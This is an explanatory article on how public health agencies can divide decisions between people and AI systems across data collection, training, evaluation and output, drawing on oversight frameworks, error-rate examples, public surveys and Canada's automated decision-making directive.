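# Human oversight of AI in public health: which decisions should stay with people at each stage

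## AI in public health and the four stages where people can check it

Public health protects and improves the health of whole communities rather than treating individual patients. Public health agencies, from county health departments to the World Health Organization (WHO), track infections, run screening programmes, warn people about hazards and decide where scarce help should go. Many now do parts of this work with artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from data. Human oversight is the work people do to direct, check and correct these systems. Agencies often adopt AI to save labour, so they cannot check everything by hand. They have to decide which steps can run unattended, which a person should review, and which decisions a person should make from the start.

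### How public health differs from clinical care

Doctors usually treat people who came for help, but public health programmes mostly reach people who feel well and did not ask for anything, as *Towards public health ethics* points out. Only a small share of the people a programme reaches will ever benefit personally, so they have less reason than a sick person to accept a risk. Health authorities also have legal powers that doctors lack, and in some circumstances can restrict what one person does to protect others. They often gather data about individuals without asking each one for consent. WHO's 2017 guidance on disease surveillance, which the article *AI Governance* treats as a useful precedent for AI, is meant to balance the common good and equity against respect for the individual.

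According to *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, institutions rather than individual clinicians choose and carry out most public health measures. A doctor who misreads a scan harms one patient, but an agency that builds a bad rule into its software repeats the mistake in every case the rule covers, and there may be nobody close enough to any single case to notice. Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu levels from web searches, is a well-known failure of this sort. It greatly overestimated flu levels, partly because people's search habits changed, and Google eventually shut it down (Oleribe, Uzoaru and colleagues, 2026, *Transforming Public Health Practice with Artificial Intelligence*).

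WHO lists 12 essential public health functions, and Brunelli, Fonda and Brusaferro (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Core Public Health Competency*, suggest a use of AI for every one. The main uses are these:

- **Surveillance:** software scans emergency department notes and other reports for unusual clusters of illness.
- **Forecasting:** a model estimates future demand, such as next month's calls to a health advice line.
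- **Screening:** software reads chest X-rays or other test material to pick out people who may have a disease such as tuberculosis.
- **Allocation of help:** a model ranks people or places by predicted need, and the agency sends staff or supplies to those at the top.
- **Public messaging:** chatbots answer questions about vaccines, symptoms or benefits, and other tools adapt health advice for different audiences.

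### One county model, four stages

In an invented example, a large county has 1,000 neighbourhoods and a team of outreach workers who hand out naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. The health department wants a model to flag, every six months, the neighbourhoods where someone is likely to die of an overdose, so the workers can go there first. People can step in at four stages of the work, which together make up the pipeline: data collection, training, evaluation and final output.

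**Data collection.** Someone has to choose the records the model will learn from. Death certificates and ambulance call-outs are obvious candidates, and software can remove duplicates and match addresses to neighbourhoods. Arrest records are harder to judge because they partly reflect where the police patrol. An epidemiologist and a privacy officer could decide together whether to use them. It would help to ask outreach workers too, who may know of streets where the data undercount overdoses because people are afraid to call an ambulance.

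**Training.** The model needs a target, a quantity to predict. The county cares about deaths, but there are few to learn from. Ambulance call-outs are more common, but they depend on who is willing to call. A data scientist can explain the trade-off, and the county's health officer, who answers for the programme, could make the choice. Zahid, Sharma and Ahmed (2026), in *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, argue that choosing what an allocation model should aim for is a political and ethical decision that agencies should not pass off as a technical one.

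Much of the rest of training is well suited to automation. *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* (Harrison, Tatton and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the UK Health Security Agency to forecast demand for health services from young children with coughs and chest infections. The team trained 252 versions of its model and kept the one with the smallest error. But the error score combined mistakes about the height of the peak with mistakes about its date, and somebody still had to decide how much each should count.

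**Evaluation.** Before anyone relies on the model, the county tests it on data from months that the developers left out of training. Software can calculate the scores, but a person has to decide what score is good enough, preferably before the results come in. The health officer could do this with an analyst who did not build the model. They might also check whether the model works as well in the rural half of the county as in the city.

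Rhode Island has a real model of this kind. Gray, Krieger and colleagues (2025) report in *Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers* that it consistently identifies a fifth of neighbourhoods where at least 40% of overdoses occur over the next six months. A fifth of neighbourhoods chosen at random would contain about 20% of overdoses, so the model clearly beats chance. A tougher test is to compare it with a list of last year's worst-hit neighbourhoods, which takes almost no work to make.

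**Final output.** Once the county has a list of flagged neighbourhoods, the outreach supervisor could follow it or override it by changing or rejecting it. The health officer could decide who else may see it. In Rhode Island, three organisations that serve people who use drugs could consult the forecasts on an online dashboard when deciding where to send staff. Everyone with access signed an agreement not to share the information with law enforcement. The researchers also ran workshops for the staff, beginning with ten hours on topics such as rates, percentages and map reading. In focus groups, however, staff at all three organisations said they were short-staffed and covering several jobs, so they did not always have time to study a dashboard.

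By the last stage, people have already made many of the important choices. A supervisor who receives a list of neighbourhoods cannot tell from the list that the model used arrest records, or that it predicts ambulance calls instead of deaths.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system takes in data and produces a result, but they use the terms loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) clearly distinguishes two of the terms by what happens if the person does nothing.

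With a **human in the loop**, no decision takes effect until a person makes or approves it. Baum and Laux compare this to a gate. In the county, the supervisor would have to sign off each outreach route before it became final. A required signature counts as a gate even if the supervisor barely reads the page.

A **human on the loop** monitors a system that acts by default, and can step in. Baum and Laux call this a switch. Here the software would send routes to the workers' phones every morning while the supervisor watched a map and cancelled any route that looked wrong. The supervisor's screen might look the same under both arrangements, but if the supervisor were ill, the switch would let workers go out on unchecked routes, whereas the gate would keep them from going out at all.

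A **human over the loop**, or "in command", sets the aims and limits and reviews overall results instead of single cases. The county's board of health might rule that only outreach teams may use the model, cap the number of neighbourhoods it can flag, and compare overdose deaths across districts twice a year. Baum and Laux class this as an advance or delayed form of being on the loop. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, name it separately. The separate name is useful in public health because the people who set the limits are rarely those who handle the daily list.

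One system can have people in all three positions, and Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining them according to the stakes. Each position has a typical weakness. People who must approve many cases start approving them without careful review, people who watch a screen lose concentration, and people who review totals find out late when an individual has been harmed. Baum and Laux add that a person in the right position usually also needs the information, ability and authority to intervene. The degree of oversight, meaning how much a person must do before, during or after a step for it to count as properly checked, is therefore a separate choice from the person's position. Official risk levels are one way to set it, and studies of how often reviewers catch errors can show whether it works.

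### Counting the errors

Anyone who evaluates the county's model needs a few standard measures. Suppose the county tests it on a past six-month period in which 50 of the 1,000 neighbourhoods had an overdose death.

| | Overdose death | No overdose death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
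| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A **false positive** is a flagged neighbourhood that had no death, and a **false negative** is an unflagged neighbourhood that had one. **Sensitivity** is the share of neighbourhoods with a death that the model flagged, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. **Specificity** is the share of neighbourhoods without a death that it did not flag, 855 out of 950, or 90%. The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged neighbourhoods that had a death, 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

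A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity can be wrong in 70% of its flags because deaths are rare. The false flags, 10% of a very large group without deaths, outnumber the correct ones, 80% of a small group with them. The rarer the event, the larger the share of flags that are false. Harrison and colleagues describe a phone app that checked photographs of the penis for mpox, a viral infection that causes a rash. Its developers reported a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 87%, and the app analysed 21,000 images between June and October 2022. If 1% of those images had shown mpox (an assumed figure), the app would have flagged 189 real cases and about 2,700 false ones.

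A model with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Algorithms for Predicting Opioid Overdose Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries* tested models on older and disabled Americans with opioid prescriptions. The best models gave a higher score to someone who went on to overdose than to someone who did not more than 90% of the time. Most of the people they flagged did not overdose, because overdoses were so rare. But the models also put three-quarters of the sample into a low-risk group with almost no overdoses, which helps an agency decide where not to spend its money.

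The county can move the threshold, the score above which the model flags a neighbourhood. Lowering it would catch more of the 50 neighbourhoods with deaths but also produce more false positives. In naloxone outreach, a false positive means an unnecessary trip. The same threshold would be much harder to defend if a health authority used a score to decide whom to isolate, because a false positive would then take away someone's freedom.

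The table also shows a limit of human review. A supervisor who approves the list sees only the 135 neighbourhoods that the model flagged. The ten it missed are among the other 865, so reviewing the flags cannot find them. Someone has to go and check a sample of the neighbourhoods without a flag.

### How much use there is on record

There is little published evidence on this. For their October 2026 review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Harrison and colleagues screened 5,400 records from January 2020 to July 2025, read 155 papers in full, and included eight reports. They counted a tool only if there was evidence that someone had used it in public health practice, in a way that could affect the public. In a companion review of what AI might do for public health, they had found 44 potential uses.

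The eight reports cover chatbots, symptom checkers, demand forecasts and software that helps staff sift research papers. Five measured accuracy, two used interviews with users or staff, and one used test prompts on a chatbot. The results were mixed. At the Public Health Agency of Canada, software that sorted vaccine studies agreed with human reviewers on 98% of 21,729 citations and found some relevant ones the reviewers had missed. WHO's chatbot S.A.R.A.H. did badly when researchers gave it ten pieces of health misinformation to correct, and they judged it a "potential threat to erode trust in the WHO itself". S.A.R.A.H., the mpox app and a Canadian COVID-19 chatbot have since gone offline.

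The most useful of the eight for studying oversight comes from South Korea, where an AI system called CareCall phones socially isolated people and alerts public agency workers to possible problems. Workers told interviewers that it helped them reach more people and uncovered needs they might otherwise have missed. It also gave them more work, since some people did not answer, perhaps because they disliked talking to a machine, and workers had to call back after each unanswered call to check that the person was safe.

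The review's scope limits how far its findings generalise. It covers only settings relevant to high-income countries and excludes clinical care. It also excludes outbreaks, including local disease modelling, because other researchers have studied AI in outbreaks extensively. Rajamani (2025), for example, mapped its uses in infectious disease control. The review may also miss AI use in small health departments that do not publish journal articles about it.

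Surveys suggest that public health agencies do use AI. *AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026) reports that 83% of the 54 districts that answered a statewide survey knew of AI use among their staff. Even if none of the 57 districts that didn't respond used AI, that would still be about 40% of the state's districts. Much of this use is probably office work, since 93% of the responding districts did not allow AI tools to access sensitive data. State and territorial agencies show a similar pattern. *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026), a survey by ASTHO, the association of these agencies' chief health officials, found that 30% of agencies used AI for administration and about a third used none. Only six agencies, or 14%, used it for surveillance, anomaly detection or prediction. Among the responding Ohio districts, 28% had a written AI policy, and a third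 could not name anyone clearly in charge of AI decisions.

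## Reasons to keep a decision with a person, and reasons not to

Governments widely agree that people should have the last word on important automated decisions. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed a right to human review, and the endorsers together govern most of the world's population. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, in fields such as health care and transport, although there is significant evidence that automation works well in those fields.

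People who want to reserve a decision for a person usually give one of four reasons besides accuracy: the decision trades one value against another, somebody has to answer for it, the people affected have a right to a human decision, or the decision uses coercive powers that need democratic authority. These reasons call for different kinds of human involvement, and few require a person to look at every case.

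### The case from accuracy

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that statistical rules would predict better than trained clinicians. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) collects later evidence supporting this, most of it from criminal justice. For example, when probation officers overrode the scores of tools that predict reoffending, the predictions became less accurate overall. Huq concludes that human review "seems generally to increase net error rates".

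People also disagree with one another. Until 2005, US federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, the differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. By one estimate, being assigned a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation "noise" in their book of that name. Another example would be two health officers who read the same outbreak report and give opposite advice.

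Huq's one example from public health is Flint, Michigan, a city known for lead in its drinking water. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate.

Human decisions also take time. Adam, Osmaan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* that late detection leaves less time to investigate and respond to an outbreak. They cite an early-warning system that gave warning a median of 9.3 days before official confirmation. Waiting three days for a person to review each alert would use up about a third of that lead. A short-staffed agency that doesn't automate a decision may not make it at all. But nearly a quarter of the system's alerts were false, and Adam and colleagues think such signals should prompt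 an investigation, not replace one. An agency could let the software alert its own investigators immediately and still have a person decide whether to warn the public.

The evidence from probation offices doesn't apply to everything a health agency does. A tool that predicts reoffending makes the same kind of prediction thousands of times, and its developers can later find out how often it was right. Huq accepts that machines are a poor choice where there is too little historical data, where nobody can measure the thing that matters, or where the question is about causes. All three may be true of a new disease. Solove and Matsumi (2023) make a broader objection in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which are left out when the case for machines starts, as it often does, from the flaws in human judgment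 and compares error rates.

### Decisions that trade one value against another

Some decisions have no right answer for a model to learn. Suppose a county is considering closing its schools during a flu epidemic. A model can estimate how many infections this would prevent, but data cannot settle how many lost school days are worth one avoided hospital stay. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, 2026) describes a "tug-of-war" in emergencies between health and other priorities, such as economic stability, with different groups affected in very different ways. Even Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component.

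This is a good argument, but it does not show that a person must weigh the values again in every case. A board of health could decide once how many wasted outreach trips it would accept to reach one more at-risk neighbourhood, and software could apply that decision every six months.

Several governments instead put their safeguard at the end of the process. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes a Canadian rule that a person must make the final decision in federal cases likely to have a high impact. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also presents staff discretion as an essential safeguard for its Family Screening Tool, which helps staff decide which child-welfare reports to investigate. By then the designers have made most of the value choices, but some late discretion is still useful because rules can't account for conflicts that nobody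 foresaw. For example, an outreach rule written when naloxone was plentiful may be a bad one in a shortage.

How people should make such choices is a separate problem. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, an article about software that advises doctors, criticizes guidelines for requiring a human without specifying what kind of reasoning that person should do. It proposes co-reasoning, in which doctor and patient work out together what the software's output means and what to do about it. The proposal draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant.

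The article treats patients as "fellow workers" who ask questions and test the answers, as well as stating their preferences. They don't need medical expertise to do this. A doctor who expects a patient to ask why has to find a justification other than the machine's recommendation. The article proposes this as a remedy for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because warning doctors about the bias has had little success. It reports no trial of the remedy. It also warns that a doctor who trusts software's prediction of opioid misuse over the patient's own account may refuse pain relief to someone who needs it.

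Guidelines often tell people to balance ethical principles, such as accuracy and explainability, against each other, but there is no common scale on which to weigh them. O'Neill instead proposes integrating the principles, using each to work out what the others require. For example, a patient may not need a causal account of how the software reached a diagnosis. It could be enough to learn that experts labelled its training data. On this view, explainability means something different for this patient, rather than being sacrificed for accuracy.

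The article answers the objection that all this is vague and demanding by saying that the details must depend on the setting, and it concedes that some conflicts will remain. The bigger difficulty for public health is that there is usually no patient present to question the model, as when it ranks 1,000 neighbourhoods. The closest substitute in the article is a representative body, including patient groups, that deliberates about whether and how an institution uses a tool. A county could set up a similar body of residents, outreach workers and people who use drugs, and consult it before choosing what the model should predict.

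### Someone to answer for the result

If outreach workers skip a district and three people there die of overdoses, the county's elected board will want to know why. Somebody has to be able to explain the decision and face consequences if the explanation is bad enough, and software cannot be dismissed or shamed. Adam and colleagues therefore want every consequential decision to be traceable to identifiable institutions and decision-makers.

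*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* uses the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between answerability and accountability. An answerable person can respond to a request for reasons, and an accountable person is open to sanctions when a decision falls short. A health officer can be both for a whole system without approving each case, because the officer approved the target, saw the test results and could have withdrawn the model.

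Requiring a person to sign off on an AI's decision can make things worse if that person has little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies accidents in which people blamed a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. The operator became a **moral crumple zone**, taking the blame and protecting the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

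One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much was left. Operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on "human error". The operators had made a serious mistake, but they were acting on wrong information from a badly designed control room, and the plant's managers had put up with a recurring fault in the pipes.

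Elish's cases show how this kind of blame arises but not how common it is. A recent survey suggests that health workers should expect it. For King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), the polling company Focaldata asked 2,093 UK adults whom they would hold most responsible if a professional missed a problem on a scan that AI had helped them read. In response, 34% chose the professional, 24% chose the hospital or National Health Service (NHS) trust that introduced the AI, 20% said responsibility would be shared, 10% chose the regulators, and 6% chose the company that developed the AI.

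Agencies gain very little safety by putting a person in the loop just to have someone to blame. ai@cam (2026), a University of Cambridge programme, warns that this sort of oversight can become superficial, with a person only nominally responsible. Before assigning the job, an agency can test the arrangement by asking what the reviewer could have known and done about last year's worst error. If the answer is nothing, the responsibility belongs with whoever chose the system.

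### A right to a human decision

The arguments so far concern good government, but another concerns the person affected by the decision. Supporters of a right to a human decision say that people should be able to take part in decisions about themselves and supply facts the machine lacks, and that officials should treat them as individuals rather than as members of a statistical group. Huq discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the mistake until a conscientious official checked.

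Huq is sympathetic to Taylor but thinks a right to a human decision is the wrong lesson. Facing an official can be humiliating, and some people who claim welfare may prefer a machine that does not judge them. It is also not obviously wrong to act on statistics about groups, since governments already rely on population-wide evidence when they require vaccines for schoolchildren.

Huq's most practical objection to a right to human review is that people with money and education are more likely to appeal, including some whom the system correctly turned down. A reviewer who cannot tell wrong refusals from correct ones will make new mistakes, and help given in error may come at the expense of someone who needs it. Huq would rather fix the data, audit the whole system and give people "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

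That remedy would do more for the next applicant than for Taylor, who needed somewhere to live. It also depends on the agency finding its own errors, and individual complaints are one way to find them. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. Their examples of important decisions include the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. A right to contest takes less staff time than a right to a human decision because a person reviews a decision only when someone objects.

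In public health, though, people often don't know there is anything to object to. Taylor at least knew that she had not got her housing. Residents of a neighbourhood that the model ranked 136th get no visit from an outreach worker and no refusal letter. A right to contest would be of little use to them unless the county published how it ranks places and let community groups challenge the ranking.

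### Coercion and democratic authority

In a serious emergency, decisions about using coercive powers often pass from health experts to elected officials. According to Campbell, this is because voters hold the officials responsible for the outcome, and sometimes only the officials have the necessary legal powers. Every US governor, for instance, can declare an emergency, which may allow the state to redirect funds or suspend laws. Campbell concludes that AI should support such decisions but never make them.

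Elected officials have the authority to decide, but Campbell notes that they often have little public health training and are prone to well-known errors of judgment under pressure. Democratic authority also doesn't always require attention to individual cases, since legislatures pass laws that change millions of lives without hearing from each person affected. Software that applied a rule would not obviously be undemocratic if a legislature had openly adopted the rule and could see its effects and repeal it.

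One good reason to have a person decide each coercive case, unrelated to accuracy, is that automation makes state power easy to use. Huq raises this point about armed drones, where keeping a human role might limit the number of strikes. Likewise, an agency that could issue isolation orders automatically could issue 10,000 almost as easily as ten. If an official has to sign each order, the official's time limits how many people the agency can confine. In naloxone outreach, requiring a signature would delay help with no benefit in return.

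### Predicting outbreaks and profiling people

An agency can also gain power over people by learning more about them, without giving any orders. Adam and colleagues propose a boundary between predicting how a disease will spread and profiling the people who might spread it. In their view, the ethical risk grows with each step as a system moves from observing illness to inferring hidden traits, predicting behaviour, classifying people and finally intervening. Phone locations, web searches and fitness tracker data make these steps easier, often without people's knowledge.

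Adam and colleagues accept contact tracing and targeted vaccination, which both involve judging the risk to particular people, so the boundary does not simply separate populations from individuals. They require such measures to serve a clearly defined health purpose, be necessary and proportionate, use limited data and have safeguards against misuse. They object to persistent profiles, opaque scores and automated interventions, and above all to "mission creep", in which data collected for an outbreak ends up with the police or border officials. They think a model can lose its public health justification even as its predictions improve.

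The overdose model from the county example flags neighbourhoods. The health department might be tempted to score named residents too, using pharmacy records and phone locations. The scores could save lives if only outreach workers saw them, but could do great harm if the police obtained them. Adam and colleagues' conditions do not set an exact limit, but they show that a forecast's accuracy cannot determine where to stop. Someone with the authority to refuse has to decide that before the department collects the data.

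### What the public wants

The most detailed figures come from Britain and are mostly about medical care, so they are only a rough guide to attitudes towards outbreak detection or outreach. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 members of the UK public and 2,027 NHS staff between July and October 2025. Most took part online, but the public sample included 240 telephone interviews with people at risk of digital exclusion. The survey asked the public which of two statements mattered more:

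| Statement A | Chose A | Chose B | Statement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a lot of evidence that AI tools work | 72% | 28% | AI tools are available quickly |
| Strict rules are in place | 71% | 29% | Companies are encouraged to develop AI in the UK |
| A human checks the AI's outputs | 70% | 30% | People get test results as quickly as possible |
| AI tools are as accurate as possible | 50% | 50% | We can explain why AI tools produced their results |
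| People get health advice as quickly as possible | 45% | 55% | People always get health advice from a person |

The survey also included an experiment in which half the public sample was told that staff would check the AI's decisions, and half was told that nobody was meant to. Support was markedly lower without a check, most of all for diagnosis and treatment. The gap was slightly smaller than in 2024.

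A forced choice like "human checks or speed" leaves out how long the wait would be and how many errors the check would catch. In March 2026, King's College London instead asked people to select every circumstance in which they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without review. While 36% said that a professional must always review these decisions, 27% would accept unreviewed decisions for minor or non-urgent conditions, 23% once AI had proved as accurate as professionals, and 16% if it significantly reduced waiting times. People also seem to recognise that doctors can perform worse when tired. When asked whom they trusted more to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke, 58% favoured a doctor over AI, but only 45% favoured a doctor "at the end of a long and busy shift".

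People who have more time to think about AI in health still want checks. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes three workshops in spring 2026, in which 78 participants discussed how to regulate it. They saw the potential benefits but put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that support depended on strong safeguards. These preferences may not last, as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may one day call for AI to make governmental decisions.

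Public opinion is good evidence of what people will accept, which matters to agencies that rely on voluntary cooperation, but it is poor evidence of whether human checks work. A health department that promises a human check because people want one should find out what the check achieves, because otherwise it will be relying on trust it hasn't earned.

### Factual estimates and value choices

Much of this disagreement becomes easier to handle if an agency separates factual estimates from value choices. A **factual estimate**, such as how many intensive care beds a region will need in three weeks, can be checked against later events. A **value choice** is about what to do in response, such as how many planned operations to cancel to free up beds. More data would help two officials who disagree about the estimate, but they could agree on every number and still disagree about how many operations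 to cancel.

Campbell describes an invented state that uses a model to forecast demand for hospital beds each day during flu season, while officials decide when to activate emergency plans and move patients. Midway through the season a more severe strain appears, and the model, trained on milder years, predicts too few admissions. Epidemiologists notice within 48 hours and correct the forecast. The forecast and the operational decisions both needed people, but for different reasons. The epidemiologists were there because they might have information the model lacked, and they could reasonably hand the forecast back to the software if its record showed that they rarely did. The officials' claim to make the operational decisions doesn't depend on predicting better than the model, so a better model would not weaken it.

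Many decisions combine a factual estimate with a value judgment. Setting the threshold in the overdose model, which looks technical, requires both an estimate of how many deaths each setting would miss and a choice about how many wasted trips are worth making to prevent one death. An analyst can prepare a table of the likely results at five thresholds, but the health officer should choose among them.

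## Rules and scales that match oversight to risk

By separating factual estimates from value choices, an agency can tell which decisions should stay with a person, but not how closely people need to supervise the rest. Several governments have tried to settle this with scales that tie the amount of human involvement to the harm a mistake could do. Engineers had such scales much earlier, because they had to decide how much of a cockpit or control room to automate.

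### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale with ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer acts on its own suggestion only if a person approves, an arrangement Baum and Laux call a gate. Level 6 is a switch, because the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer acts.

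A single number can't adequately describe the level of automation in a system that does several jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides automation into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and lets the level differ for each. In the county example, software could collect ambulance records and score every neighbourhood unsupervised, then propose several outreach routes for the supervisor to choose from.

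Parasuraman and colleagues judge a level of automation mainly by how it affects the people still involved. They consider workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency, and the loss of skills that people no longer practise. Reliability and the severity of a bad outcome come second. Official rules mostly reverse this order, grading the harm first and then requiring human oversight, with less emphasis on how that work will affect the person doing it.

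The four functions describe what a finished system does each time it runs, so they all belong to the final-output stage of the pipeline, even though they resemble its four stages. For example, acquiring information means receiving this week's ambulance records, while the data-collection stage includes the earlier decision to use ambulance records and leave out arrest records. None of the functions covers choosing a target or a passing score. A county that set levels only for the functions could have a supervisor carefully checking every route and still leave the choice of target to whoever wrote the code.

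### Canada's four impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, sorts the federal government's automated decisions into four levels. The level determines how much outside review a system gets, who must approve it, and whether a person must make the final decision.

A department works out the level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk answers add up to at most 169 points, and the percentage of that maximum determines the level. Twenty of the questions concern impact, including effects on rights, health and well-being, economic interests and the environment. They also cover how long the effects would last and whether they could be reversed. If the safeguard answers score at least 80% of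 their maximum, the department takes 15% off the risk score.

| Level | Score | Likely effects | Human role (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | No direct involvement needed |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | No direct involvement needed |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision |
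| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision |

The descriptions of the levels suggest why the line falls between II and III. If software sends someone the wrong vaccine reminder, a phone call can correct it, so handling complaints and checking samples afterwards is enough. Two weeks of confinement can't be undone, so that decision has to be checked before it takes effect. The directive also notes that the law requires more procedural fairness for more significant decisions. At level III the head of the department must approve the whole system, and at level IV the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must do so.

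A grave effect on health doesn't by itself put a system in level III. The impact questions are worth up to 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points anywhere else would score 31%, which is level II, although no real project would score zero on everything else.

The discount for safeguards can also remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. A project with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is level III, but good safeguards lower the score to 48%, or level II, where that requirement doesn't apply. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score, so a system can be rated as less risky because the department knows too little about it.

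The wording has changed since 2023. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, kept the line between levels II and III but described the human role on each side in more detail. At levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and could override the system. At levels III and IV, they would also review its recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would have to record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults.

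The government then amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the changes. The amended directive still seems to require a human final decision at the top two levels. The assessment tool's instructions, dated May 2026, still tie the extent of human involvement to the level, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same rule for the top two levels, although it cites the 2023 text.

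### Two public health systems on the Canadian scale

Travellers entering Canada during the COVID-19 pandemic used the ArriveCAN app to submit their vaccination records. The Public Health Agency of Canada assessed the app in October 2021 and placed it in level II, partly because its errors looked easy to undo. If the app couldn't recognise a proof of vaccination, a border officer would inspect the document by hand.

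On 28 June 2022, the border agency released a new version of ArriveCAN with a bug. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023), about 10,200 Apple users then received messages wrongly telling them to quarantine, with the threat of a fine of up to $5,000. The agency had run more than 4,500 test cases before the release without finding the bug.

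Officers reviewed these travellers and got the answer right, using a separate program that made its own assessment and correctly showed them as exempt. But that program didn't display the app's incorrect result, and the app's record changed only if an officer changed something on the screen. The officers saw nothing to change, so the error stayed in the record and the app sent out the orders.

The border agency identified the bug on 14 July through travellers' complaints. Quarantine lasted 14 days, so someone who arrived on the first day of the bug and obeyed could already have completed it. A full quarantine did not match the brief, reversible effect on which the level II rating was based.

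The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that an adverse decision about a traveller should require a "positive action" by an identifiable person, such as selecting an option or signing a form. The system should record what information the person relied on, and nothing should happen to the traveller until the person has acted. This specification is more useful than "human in the loop" because a tester can check it before release.

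A tool that recommended which travellers to send to a quarantine facility would probably belong in level III, because quarantine restricts people's freedom and an appeal could not give back the days they lost. An official would therefore have to make each final decision, and under the commissioner's test the software could not issue an order by default.

The scale probably wouldn't apply to the county's overdose model, even if a federal department ran it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the rules to administrative decisions, which affect a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. Ranking neighbourhoods, forecasting admissions and spotting clusters of illness usually don't affect any of these. For systems that support policy decisions, the guide only suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily.

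Within that scope, the directive applies to any system that shows an officer a score or summary while they are deciding, even if the officer makes the decision. It also applies to small pilots that affect real people.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well departments follow the rule on final decisions. In November 2025 Canada published a register of 409 government AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that the register describes the technology but obscures the human discretion and training needed to run it. The study covered the register and not the systems themselves, so human reviewers may well exist, but citizens can't use the register to check.

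### Influence and consequence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a simpler way to rate risk in draft guidance it announced in the Federal Register (2025). The guidance covers AI that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the job the model will do. It then rates the model's risk from two factors, which the software vendor IntuitionLabs lists as model influence and decision consequence. **Model influence** is how much the output counts towards the decision compared with other evidence. **Decision consequence** is how much harm a wrong decision would do. A riskier model needs stronger evidence that it is credible.

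The same two factors would work in public health. Suppose a model reports a possible measles cluster at a school. If the county closes the school on that report alone, the model's influence and the consequence are both high. The county could reduce the model's influence by waiting for laboratory results, or reduce the consequence by phoning the school nurse instead of closing the building. Canada's total score does not show this choice because it adds dozens of answers together.

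A model's influence on decisions is hard to rate accurately. If a supervisor is formally free to weigh the model against local knowledge but follows it 98 times out of 100, the model has a great deal of influence. An agency would do better to rate influence from a log of past decisions than from a procedure manual or an organisation chart.

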